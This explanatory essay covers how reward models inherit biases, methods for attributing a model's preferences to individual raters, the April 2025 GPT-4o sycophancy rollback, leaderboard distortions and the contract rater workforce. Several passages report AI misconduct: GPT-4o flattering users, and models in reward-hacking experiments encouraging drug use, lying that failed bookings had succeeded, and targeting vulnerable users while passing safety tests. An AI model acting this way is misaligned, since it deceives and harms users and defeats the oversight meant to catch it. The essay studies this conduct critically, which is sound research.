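Raters may not be responsible for what an auditor finds in a reward model, because the model usually starts as a language model that already has preferences of a sort. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, and those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement. In one case, a developer had used the same preference data on both, and the top answers were variations of "Love" for Gemma and "Freedom" for Llama.

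To isolate the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on small versions of Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then a gap remained between these models and others built on Alibaba's Qwen. One-word answers are a narrow test, and a large company may have far more preference data than this. Still, an auditor who found that the Llama model favoured freedom might have blamed individualistic raters, even though the same raters' judgements had produced a Gemma model that favoured love. Comparing two reward models trained on the same data from different base models helps guard against this mistake, though it can't detect a bias that both base models share.

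How far these findings apply to commercial products is also uncertain. The reward models in these audits are all open, and none has more than 27 billion parameters. The one in *SEAL* has 435 million, and Elle gathered most of the scores in the third quarter of 2024. Outsiders can usually test only a company's finished model, whose behaviour mixes the effects of pre-training, example answers and every reward signal. The open audits show which biases can arise and how to look for them. A company could run the same tests on its own reward models in an afternoon or two.

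An auditor with access to a company's reward model still could not tell from it which raters caused a bias. In the example of the panicking user, a pool that splits 55 to 45 in favour of sympathy may contain two groups with different views, or only people who waver, or an even split plus one prolific rater who supplied a tenth of the judgements and chose sympathy every time. The developer might respond to the first by changing its recruitment, to the second by rewriting the question and to the third by limiting how much one person can rate, but all three pools lead to the same scores. To choose between these remedies, the developer has to estimate how much each person's judgements moved the result.

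## Methods for attributing a model's preferences to particular raters

The exact way to measure one person's effect is to retrain the reward model without their judgements and compare the two versions. Suppose ten raters judge the replies to the panicking user, and six prefer the sympathetic one (A). The fitted gap is ln(6/4), or 0.405. Removing one of those six would make it ln(5/4), or 0.223, so that rater contributed +0.182. Removing one of the four who preferred the brisk reply (B) would make it ln(6/3), or 0.693, so that rater contributed −0.288.

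Each of them cast one vote, but the B-voter had more effect because there were fewer B-voters. The ten contributions also don't add up to the gap, since they sum to −0.06 and the gap is +0.405. Leaving a rater out shows what would have happened without them, not their share of the credit or blame.

Retraining once per rater would mean training about 40 extra reward models for a pool the size of InstructGPT's, which a large company could afford, but it is impractical for a product with millions of voters. One retraining per rater may also not be enough, because two runs on identical data can give different models if the starting values or the order of the data differ. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) holds these random choices fixed, so that any remaining difference comes from the data. This suits accountability because a person with a complaint wants to know about the model they used, not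 the average of all the models the company might have trained.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a judgement without any retraining. It starts from the finished model, works out how the parameters would move if the judgement counted slightly less, and extends that movement in a straight line to removing it entirely. For a rater, the calculation is

influence = −(gradient of validation loss)ᵀ × (Hessian)⁻¹ × (sum of the gradients of the rater's judgements)

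The last term is the pull of the rater's judgements on the parameters. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the pull in directions where the data as a whole tightly constrain the parameters. The first term converts the resulting change in the parameters into a change in a measure the developer cares about, usually the loss on a validation set, a small set of pairs whose labels the developer trusts. A positive influence means giving the rater more weight would make the reward model worse on that set.

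In the ten-rater example, the only parameter is the gap. Each A-vote pulls it up with a force of 0.4, each B-vote pulls it down with a force of 0.6, and the curvature is 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4. The estimated contribution is therefore 0.4/2.4 = +0.167 for each A-vote and −0.6/2.4 = −0.25 for each B-vote, compared with exact values of +0.182 and −0.288. The error grows with the number of raters removed. Removing three B-voters would raise the gap by 1.39, but the estimated rise is only 0.75.

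Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found the same pattern on real data. They trained simple classifiers on five datasets and removed groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples. The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small. On another dataset, a crowdworker's influence was unrelated to how many examples that person had written. Those workers wrote sentences instead of judging chatbots, but the result suggests that the rater who submits the most judgments may not have the most influence.

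The validation set deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because whoever chooses it largely decides which raters will be found at fault. If the trusted label in the example is A, the formula marks the B-voters as harmful. Changing that label to B makes it mark the A-voters instead, even though the raters, votes and reward model stay the same.

### Why the estimates weaken in large models

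Koh and colleagues' classifiers have a single best solution, and the formula assumes that training found it. A large neural network has many possible solutions, and training usually stops before it reaches any of them. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) cites critics who found in 2020 that the estimates match the results of actual retraining less well as networks get deeper and wider.

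The Hessian is also too big to compute. A reward model with 42 million trainable parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with about 1.8 quadrillion entries, so researchers approximate it. They also commonly add a small constant to each diagonal entry so that they can invert the matrix. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports poor results on three tasks and suggests that this constant may be part of the cause. In a large model, it can make the inverse close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the term that should account for the rest of the data has almost no effect.

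MAGIC avoids the approximation by differentiating through the entire training run. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the data used to train Gemma-2B to follow instructions, their predictions of its losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones, while existing methods did no better than guessing. But the method needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and many standard procedures have to be modified to achieve this. Removing one rater's judgements may also change the model more than removing the same number at random, because the judgements share that person's habits.

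### Tests on preference labels

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied approximate influence functions to reward models built on Llama 3 8B. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped some labels to favour either longer responses (6.56% of labels) or sycophantic ones (4.17%). They then checked whether they could find the flipped labels from influence scores, using validation sets in which the preferred responses were concise or free of flattery.

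The standard measure here is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen untouched one. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for methods that flagged outliers or pairs with uncertain reward-model predictions. They also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o at the same rate of false alarms, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

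An AUC of 0.80 is useful for choosing which labels to inspect but too low to justify deleting them automatically. If the scores for flipped and unflipped labels followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the flipped labels would also flag about 36% of the unflipped ones. Since few labels were flipped, only about one in seven flagged labels would actually be flipped.

Min and colleagues also tried the method on the original labels. People who re-examined the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 to be wrong, 38 to be right and 15 to be ties, compared with 13 wrong in a random 100. The method found labels that other people dispute, but this doesn't show that all of them are "mislabeled". Raters disagree about a large share of ordinary pairs, and the validation set was chosen to favour concise answers, which would make a rater who sincerely likes detail look biased.

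Their second experiment simulated both an expert rater, Alice, and a novice, Bob, so it did not test whether the method can train human raters. Each ranked responses by a weighted sum of four scores, such as correctness and verbosity, and an algorithm changed Bob's weights according to the influence of his labels on Alice's 432 validation pairs. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, while two baselines reduced it. But the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. A human novice would also have to interpret the influence scores, and might disagree with the expert about which response is correct, which the simulation ruled out.

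The method is at least practical to run. Min and colleagues compressed each judgement's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They processed 100,000 pairs in about 11 hours, then calculated the influence scores in 92 seconds. Each score is for one label, but a developer that knows who gave each label can add up a rater's scores to get a score for that rater.

### Dividing the credit

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, add up across raters to the total change in the result. A rater's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that rater is added, taken over all possible orders of adding raters one at a time.

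To apply this to the ten raters, we can add one imaginary vote to each side, which keeps the gap finite when the pool has no B-voters yet. Each A-voter then gets a value of +0.324 and each B-voter −0.402, and the ten values sum to the new gap of ln(7/5), or 0.336. Giving the imaginary votes a tenth of that weight changes the gap only slightly, to 0.397, but more than doubles each rater's apparent responsibility for it, to +0.685 for A-voters and −0.928 for B-voters.

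Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that this is a general problem with Shapley-type methods. Small, reasonable changes in how an analyst measures performance can shift the values substantially, and contributors can exploit this ambiguity with little effort. I would not want a rater's pay to depend on these values.

The other obstacle is the number of training runs, because the calculation needs a result for every combination of contributors. Nine sources of data require 511 runs, and 40 raters would require about a trillion. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, reduce the 511 runs to nine. They train one model on each source and reconstruct the combinations by adding up the changes that each source made to the log-probability of a response.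 They also trained some models on several sources in turn, and the reconstructions differed from these by no more than twice the variation between repeat runs.

This works because the model is trained on one source after another, which developers don't normally do. Suppose two groups each prefer A 75% of the time. Pooling their judgements gives a gap of 1.10, the same as for either group alone. Training on one group with DPO and then on the other, starting each time from the latest model, would ideally give 2.20. A developer therefore can't use values calculated for sequential training to work out who was responsible for a model trained on pooled judgements. The study's nine sources were sets of prompts from different origins, and an AI judge supplied the preferences, so the study provides a calculation that takes less computing but no evidence about human raters.

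### Scoring the raters themselves

A different approach estimates how reliable each rater is and gives the reliable ones more weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every pair has a hidden correct answer: A, B or a tie. Their algorithm first estimates the answers from the votes, then uses those answers to estimate how often each rater is right. It then re-estimates the answers, giving accurate raters more weight, and repeats the process until the estimates stabilize. A rater who is always right scores 1, and one who guesses at random would score about a third.

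The average score among 227 raters in the MultiPref dataset was 0.646. Most of the lowest scores belonged to raters who had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate. *PEBS* (2026) proposes per-rater shrinkage, a family of methods that pull uncertain individual estimates towards the pool's average.

Using the scores to choose and weight training pairs raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark from 35.55% to 38.30%. Most other comparisons also improved, though a few got slightly worse. Some of the gain may come from discarding close calls, since the share of pairs dropped as ties rose from 12% to 29%. The method also helped on HelpSteer2, which has no rater IDs, so Huang and colleagues used each judgement's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. Better benchmark results therefore don't show that the scores describe anyone's reliability.

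A bigger problem is that scoring raters against a hidden correct answer can confuse disagreement with carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a careless rater as someone who pays attention some of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. If this rater pays attention half the time, and all attentive raters prefer the same response, the careless rater picks it 75% of the time. A careful rater who holds a minority view on a quarter of the pairs also agrees with the majority 75% of the time, so an algorithm that compares raters with a consensus gives both the same score. Huang and colleagues say that their hidden preference isn't meant to impose a single objective answer, but raters who depart from it still lose influence.

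Ghafouri and colleagues suggest instead basing the score on how consistent a rater's own answers are, using four checks they propose. This would not penalize raters for consistently holding minority views. The developer still has to choose how to combine the checks. A rater who scores 0.9 on three of them and 0.3 on the fourth gets 0.75 if the developer averages the scores, but 0.3 if the developer uses the lowest.

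A rater's reliability is different from their influence. In the ten-rater example, a consensus-based score would rank the B-voters lower, even though each of them moved the gap further than any A-voter did.

### From the reward model to the deployed model

A provenance record can show who gave a label, and influence scores can estimate how much the label changed the reward model, but neither establishes how much it changed the model that people use.

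The table shows one B-voter's effect under the exp(r/β) rule. Their contribution to the reward model is −0.288 in every row. The last row adds a second reward signal, perhaps for correctness, that favours B by 0.405.

| Training set-up | Model gives A, all ten raters | Model gives A, without one B-voter |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, no other signal | 60% | 67% |
| β = 0.1, no other signal | 98.3% | 99.9% |
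| β = 0.1, other signal favours B | 50% | 95% |

The same vote changes the model's behaviour by less than two percentage points in one set-up and by about 45 in another, so anyone who traces a rater's influence only as far as the reward model may badly misjudge the rater's effect on users.

Attribution is harder in reinforcement learning because changing a score also affects which responses the model writes, and learns from, in later rounds. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that ignoring this effect could produce errors that compound exponentially, and they limit their method to one round at a time.

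Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, try to follow a sample's effect across rounds of training. In a simulated moon-landing task, they found samples that looked harmful in the short term but helped later. They also tested their predictions against retraining on two simulated walking robots, over two rounds. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later training. This is an improvement, but a correlation of 0.2 is far too weak to support a claim about an individual rater.

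These methods also attribute behaviour to the responses a model sampled during training rather than to the human labels behind their scores. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which scores sampled responses in language-model training, calls attribution in this phase "a critical gap". To connect a rater to a deployed chatbot, someone would have to estimate how the rater's labels changed the score of every sampled response and how those changes affected later rounds, and none of these studies does both.

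A developer can get a rougher answer by comparing choices at each stage. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) treats human raters, reward models and language models as separate sources of preferences, which can differ on the same pairs of responses. If raters and the reward model both favour sympathetic responses but the finished model doesn't, the cause probably lies in the later training. This comparison can narrow the search to a stage, but it can't identify individual raters. For a serious complaint, the only direct test is to rerun the whole training process without the suspect judgements, preferably several times. This is expensive to do for one rater but more realistic for an entire feedback source.

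### What attribution costs raters

All of these methods require a record of which judgements came from the same person. A company can replace names with random codes, but a rater's demographic profile may still identify them. Six age bands, three genders, five ethnic groups and five levels of education make 450 combinations, so most raters in a pool of 40 would probably have a combination that no one else shared. Anyone who knew a rater's background could find their code, and with it everything they had said about religion, politics or suicide. A vendor's payment and login records could identify raters even without a profile.

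Differential privacy is the standard formal protection. Its label version requires that changing one label alter the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The simplest method is to flip some labels at random before anyone stores them, keeping each true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The developer knows the flipping rate and can correct the totals for it, but needs more data. The table shows how much more for a pool that splits 60 to 40.

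| ε per label | True labels kept | Judgements needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 1.2 times as many |
| 1 | 73% | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 | 62% | 17 times |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | About 42,000 times |

The last row matters because raters give many judgements. By simple accounting, 100 labels at ε = 1 give a rater a total of ε = 100, which is practically no protection. Keeping the total at 1 would require ε = 0.01 for each label. Adding noise during training instead reduces accuracy much less, but the developer still holds the true labels, so the guarantee protects raters only from people who see the model.

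Strong privacy for raters also conflicts with attribution, because it guarantees that the model would behave almost identically whether or not a given person took part. That leaves little individual influence to find. Some developers might welcome this, since it limits the damage that one careless or malicious rater can do.

A less drastic compromise is to keep a code that links each rater's judgements and to store their age, ethnicity and name separately. The code is enough to calculate the effect of leaving out one rater. The developer needs the personal details only to test whether a group's views had an effect. Anthropic removes user IDs from thumbs votes, which presumably rules out even the single-rater calculation unless some other code replaces them. A developer in that position can still retrain without any of the votes and see what changes.

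## What happened when product users' votes became a reward signal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT as a reward signal, alongside other changes. The new model flattered people and urged them to act on impulse. It is the model that outsiders would most like to see retrained without its users' votes. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two posts on the subject, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

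### Four days in April

OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate for release. The April candidate included changes to how the model used votes, what it remembered about each user and how recent its data were.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). They report that a handful of candidate versions reached A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions. Users preferred the responses of a version that employees called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

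Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, also generally looked good, but people who tried the model by hand had doubts. Some expert testers told OpenAI that it "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and that staff opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not told its testers to look for it and had no deployment test for it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

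OpenAI then had to choose between good test results and the unease of a few testers, and it went with the results. These were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to win thumbs-up votes should do well on those measures whether or not it has become more useful. The testers' unease was the only evidence about flattery that didn't depend on users' approval.

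The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about the chatbot's flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

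### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call" and promised reforms. Outsiders can check some of them against OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log of model changes, and two safety documents, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 update.

| Promise | Public evidence up to September 2026 | Kept? |
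|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before deployment | Scores published for GPT-5; a new test of emotional reliance for the October 2025 update | Yes, for GPT-5 |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch | A "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use of GPT-6 Astra, but no recorded launch stopped over personality | Unclear |
| Offer an opt-in "alpha" test | None in the release notes | No sign of it |
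| Give hands-on testing more weight | Decisions are internal | Outsiders can't check |
| Improve offline and A/B tests | GPT-5's early A/B tests measured how common sycophancy was | Yes, at least once |
| Measure how well models follow the published rules | Four revisions of the rules, but revisions are not measurements | Unclear |
| Announce even subtle changes, with known limitations | Regular announcements; limitations listed for a June 2025 voice update, but not for five 2026 updates to tone or style | Partly |
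| Give long-term satisfaction heavy weight | No published weights | Outsiders can't check |
| Explore "democratic feedback" | Public input led to changes in the rules in September 2025 | Yes, for the written rules |

When training GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In offline tests, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main fast model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI hasn't published the grader. If the same grader supplied the reward and measured the result, the model may partly have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that the grader detects.

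*FIGS* (2026), an independent conversational test of eight current models, suggests that sycophancy is still a problem. GPT-6 Astra failed the sycophancy test 27.4% of the time under an ordinary system prompt. Instructing it to prioritise accuracy reduced this to 3.1%, but raised its failure rate on a companion test of empathy from 0.9% to 15.5%. A developer that penalises flattery too heavily may therefore produce a model that is cold to people who need support.

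The promise about communication matters because OpenAI mentioned only "subtle changes to the way it responds" in its note for the April update, and not the votes. Its notes have since become more regular, and it published a safety document for an incremental update to GPT-5.6 in August 2026. In one entry from March 2026, OpenAI described an update that "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and conversational flow. In another, 13 days later, it announced a reduction in teasers such as "You'll never believe…". But OpenAI doesn't explain where the teasers came from, so a reader can't tell whether user feedback had encouraged them.

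The commercial pressure behind the April decision has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### What caused the flattery

Testing for sycophancy makes sense whatever caused it, but deciding whether to stop rewarding votes requires knowing how much the votes contributed. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change "may have played a part", and that together the changes weakened a primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not disclose what that signal was or how much weight it lost.

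Changes that looked beneficial separately could plausibly have done harm together. Suppose the combined reward is 0.5 higher for a frank reply than for a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this gap by 0.2. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.1, the exp(r/β) rule gives the flattering reply 0.7% of the time before the changes, 5% after any one of them and 73% after all three. Real changes to memory or data need not work through the reward, but the example shows why testing each change separately is not enough.

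Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite explanation. They report that teams examined what went into HH and found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This agrees with OpenAI's account, but it also comes from inside the company, and no outsider has the data to test it.

Users' votes also can't fully explain the sycophancy if they became a reward signal only in April. The version that OpenAI restored, which employees called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding.

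It is unclear whether OpenAI was using these votes in training for the first time. Its second post describes an "additional reward signal" based on them. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be their first such use, since OpenAI had collected them for years. But in its first post, OpenAI described thumbs votes as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Perhaps OpenAI had used them in some other way before April, or had given them less weight.

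An ablation, which retrains the model with some changes left out, would do much to settle this. Testing every combination of the three named changes would take eight versions of the model, and OpenAI presumably built some of them when it tested the changes separately. It has not published such a comparison.

### Experiments on training for approval

Researchers had shown before the update that training on votes could produce behaviour worse than flattery. In November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They used a method designed for ratings of single responses and repeated the cycle of conversation, voting and training several times.

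The model had already had safety training, yet it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, it encouraged them. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and gave better feedback when the model didn't mention it.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations vulnerable, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The change would barely affect an average over all users, and standard sycophancy and toxicity tests didn't detect it.

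The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training set, did little to stop the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another AI filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the model began to discourage users from booking at all.

A language model played the users in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The experiments show that votes like these can teach a model to manipulate people, but not how often real users vote this way or whether GPT-4o singled out particular users.

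In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question how much sycophancy comes from preferences. They tested three open model families after each stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases came after preference training, in a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, when the rate at which OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

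*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why studies disagree. The researchers tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and found two behaviours with different origins. Base models, which had only learned to predict text, already deferred to a claim in the question, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But they largely kept their answers when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every model with further training gave in more often than its base version. That training includes supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that preference judgements alone are responsible.

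Both studies used models with no more than 8 billion parameters, and neither tested votes from a live product. Their results suggest that GPT-4o probably had some tendency to please users before OpenAI rewarded votes, which fits the complaints about GG. The votes may still have done harm, because a reward can strengthen an existing tendency.

Yang and colleagues also object that blaming users' preferences shifts attention away from developers' decisions. That objection applies even if the votes did cause the April problem. Users supplied the votes, but OpenAI chose to use them as a reward signal, set their weight and released the model after its testers had expressed doubts.

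### Who votes

Unlike paid raters, product users choose which responses to judge, and their choice may depend on what they think of the response. Suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering reply, which 300 of them like and 700 dislike. If 6% of those who like it vote, compared with 2% of the others, the company receives 18 thumbs up and 14 thumbs down. The reply has 56% approval among voters, although only 30% of recipients liked it. Collecting more votes at the same rates would make the 56% figure more precise but would not correct this gap.

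The company could correct for uneven voting if it knew how likely each kind of user was to vote. It could ask a random sample of users for a rating, though some would ignore the request. Even if the voters perfectly matched all users demographically, the votes would still be skewed because some people vote when they are delighted, while others close the window in irritation.

Users also reveal more to the model than paid raters normally do. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its response, so it can exploit only weaknesses common among raters. A user's messages may reveal their politics, their mood and how easily they can be persuaded. But paid raters can favor flattery too, and training on ratings from the paid PRISM participants produced a more sycophantic model.

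There is still a good case for collecting votes, because a user knows whether the recipe worked or the code ran, while a rater reading a stranger's conversation has to guess. OpenAI says a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Users also noticed a problem within a weekend that OpenAI had missed in its evaluations.

But the users who raised the alarm mostly complained in words, while the users in the A/B test had seemed to like the same model. Both groups gave feedback, and OpenAI needed people to interpret it. This is a reason to use votes to find conversations for staff to examine. A misleading vote then wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, whereas the same vote used as a reward can change how the model treats everyone. Votes also miss faults that users can't see, such as the failed bookings in the simulations. Other checks can catch some of these. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew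 an update to its o4-mini model in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Developers can also get votes from people who are not their customers. On LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, anyone can submit a prompt and vote between two anonymous models' responses. The votes determine a public ranking and give developers training data. Hiding the models' names prevents brand loyalty from affecting the result, but these voters are also self-selected. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

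The ranking did not reveal GPT-4o's sycophancy. In late March 2025, Willison noted that the new version had just reached second place. This was apparently the GG version, which Altman later included among the overly sycophantic updates. A model could win high approval from strangers and still have the fault that OpenAI's own users soon complained about.

A month later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused the site of favouring a few large companies. They found that it let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before Llama 4's release. If 27 equally good versions were scored with random errors that had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so some of its gain from choosing the best may have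 been real.

The companies also received very different amounts of feedback. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. In their experiment, increasing arena data from zero to 70% of a model's training mix raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test with similar prompts. They interpret this as a sign of overfitting. It could also mean that the model had become better at answering the kinds of questions people ask on the site, and a test drawn from the same source can't distinguish the two.

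Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than rivals' models. They disclose this, and much of their evidence comes from public records of the votes. They recommend that the site publish every score, cap private tests at, for example, three per developer, and choose pairs of models more fairly. These changes would make it harder to select a lucky result, but a developer could still train a model to flatter voters and then cite their approval as evidence of quality.

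## Reports from inside the contract rating workforce

OpenAI pays contractors to read users' conversations with ChatGPT and judge the replies using written rules. These contractors usually work through another company and sign non-disclosure agreements, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from leaked documents, anonymous interviews and a union-led survey. These sources are fairly good evidence of the instructions raters receive and how some of them cope, but none measures the effect of the work on a trained model.

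### From laboratory to rater

Data vendors, also called brokers, supply raters and often run the projects as well. The Turkish news site Bianet lists Mercor, Surge, Micro1 and Scale AI's platform Outlier among them. Some suppliers get raters through other firms. Crossing Hurdles recruits some of the people Mercor pays to work on OpenAI's projects. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company that supplies raters to Google, employs some itself and gets others from at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity.

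Raters at the end of such a chain may not know whose model they are training. Josh Dzieza's reporting for The Verge, reproduced in Chinese in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. An advertisement from Crossing Hurdles led her to Mercor, where an AI called Melvin interviewed her. She agreed to monitoring software on her computer and joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Managers called the developer only "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced it had been cancelled.

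Katya's next job was to assess real conversations with a chatbot, partly for tone. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. Whether a tone suits a Vietnamese learner depends on the learner's community, and nothing in the account suggests that Mercor chose Katya because she knew it. She had just lost one project without warning, so she worked until she had to sleep.

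Brokers use AI interviews to choose raters. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants, and Bianet reports that AI interviewers assess how logically candidates think from the pace and rhythm of their speech. If so, the brokers may be selecting for a way of talking that has little to do with judging text.

### Whose figures

Most estimates of the workforce come from companies that sell related services. Deel, a payroll company, counts more than 70,000 AI trainers at over 600 organisations, according to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*. Deel places 58% of them in the United States, 7.2% in India, 4.6% in the Philippines and 1.7% in Kenya. ITPro does not explain how Deel counted them, and if the figures cover only Deel's customers, the country shares may not represent the industry. Deel's total is probably also too low, because Mercor claims that about 30,000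 professionals work on its platform each week, which is more than two fifths of Deel's count.

Pay figures vary even more with the source. Fortune (2026) found an average of $86 an hour on Mercor's website in January, while Mercor gave CBS News a figure of $105 for *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. The highest rate, $400 an hour for lawyers, comes from recruiters' advertisements cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

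| Who is paid | Hourly pay | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers surveyed in 2025 | $15 (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| AI trainers worldwide | $15–20 for 30%, $50–75 for 19%, over $100 for 6% | Deel |
| "Generalists" at Mercor | $50 | Mercor's listing |
| All AI training jobs through Mercor | $86 or $105 (average) | Mercor |
| Psychiatry experts at Mercor | Up to $350 | Mercor's listing |
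| Attorneys | $400 | Recruiters' advertisements |

An hourly rate is a poor guide to income when work is irregular. Mercor also claimed on its website that it paid experts about $2 million a day. Spread over 30,000 people, that is about $467 each per week, or less than five and a half hours' work at $86 an hour. The published average may also give too much weight to the best-paid jobs. One Mercor project for Meta paid $21 an hour and employed about 5,000 people at its peak. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that when the project ended, Mercor offered contractors very similar work at $16 an hour. Two of them said Mercor justified the lower rate in an email by promising steadier work and higher limits on hours.

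A developer's statement that it uses "human feedback" could therefore refer to a psychiatrist on $350 an hour or a labeller on $16.

### Project Lily

In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation of one such project at OpenAI. It reported that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several replies from ChatGPT. The ratings run from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*.

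The summary is useful because it lets OpenAI check whether two contractors who disagree about a reply read the request in the same way. An ordinary preference dataset would record only that they disagreed.

OpenAI's written guidance asks for replies that are helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". It discourages flattery, emojis, patronising language and "AI-speak". ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but may not claim experiences it has not had. A sympathetic reply that told the panicking user "I know what that's like" would therefore lose marks, even if the user found it comforting. Coyne calls this extension, because the contractors apply OpenAI's view of good style. Their ratings also give OpenAI feedback that can count against flattery even when users enjoy it.

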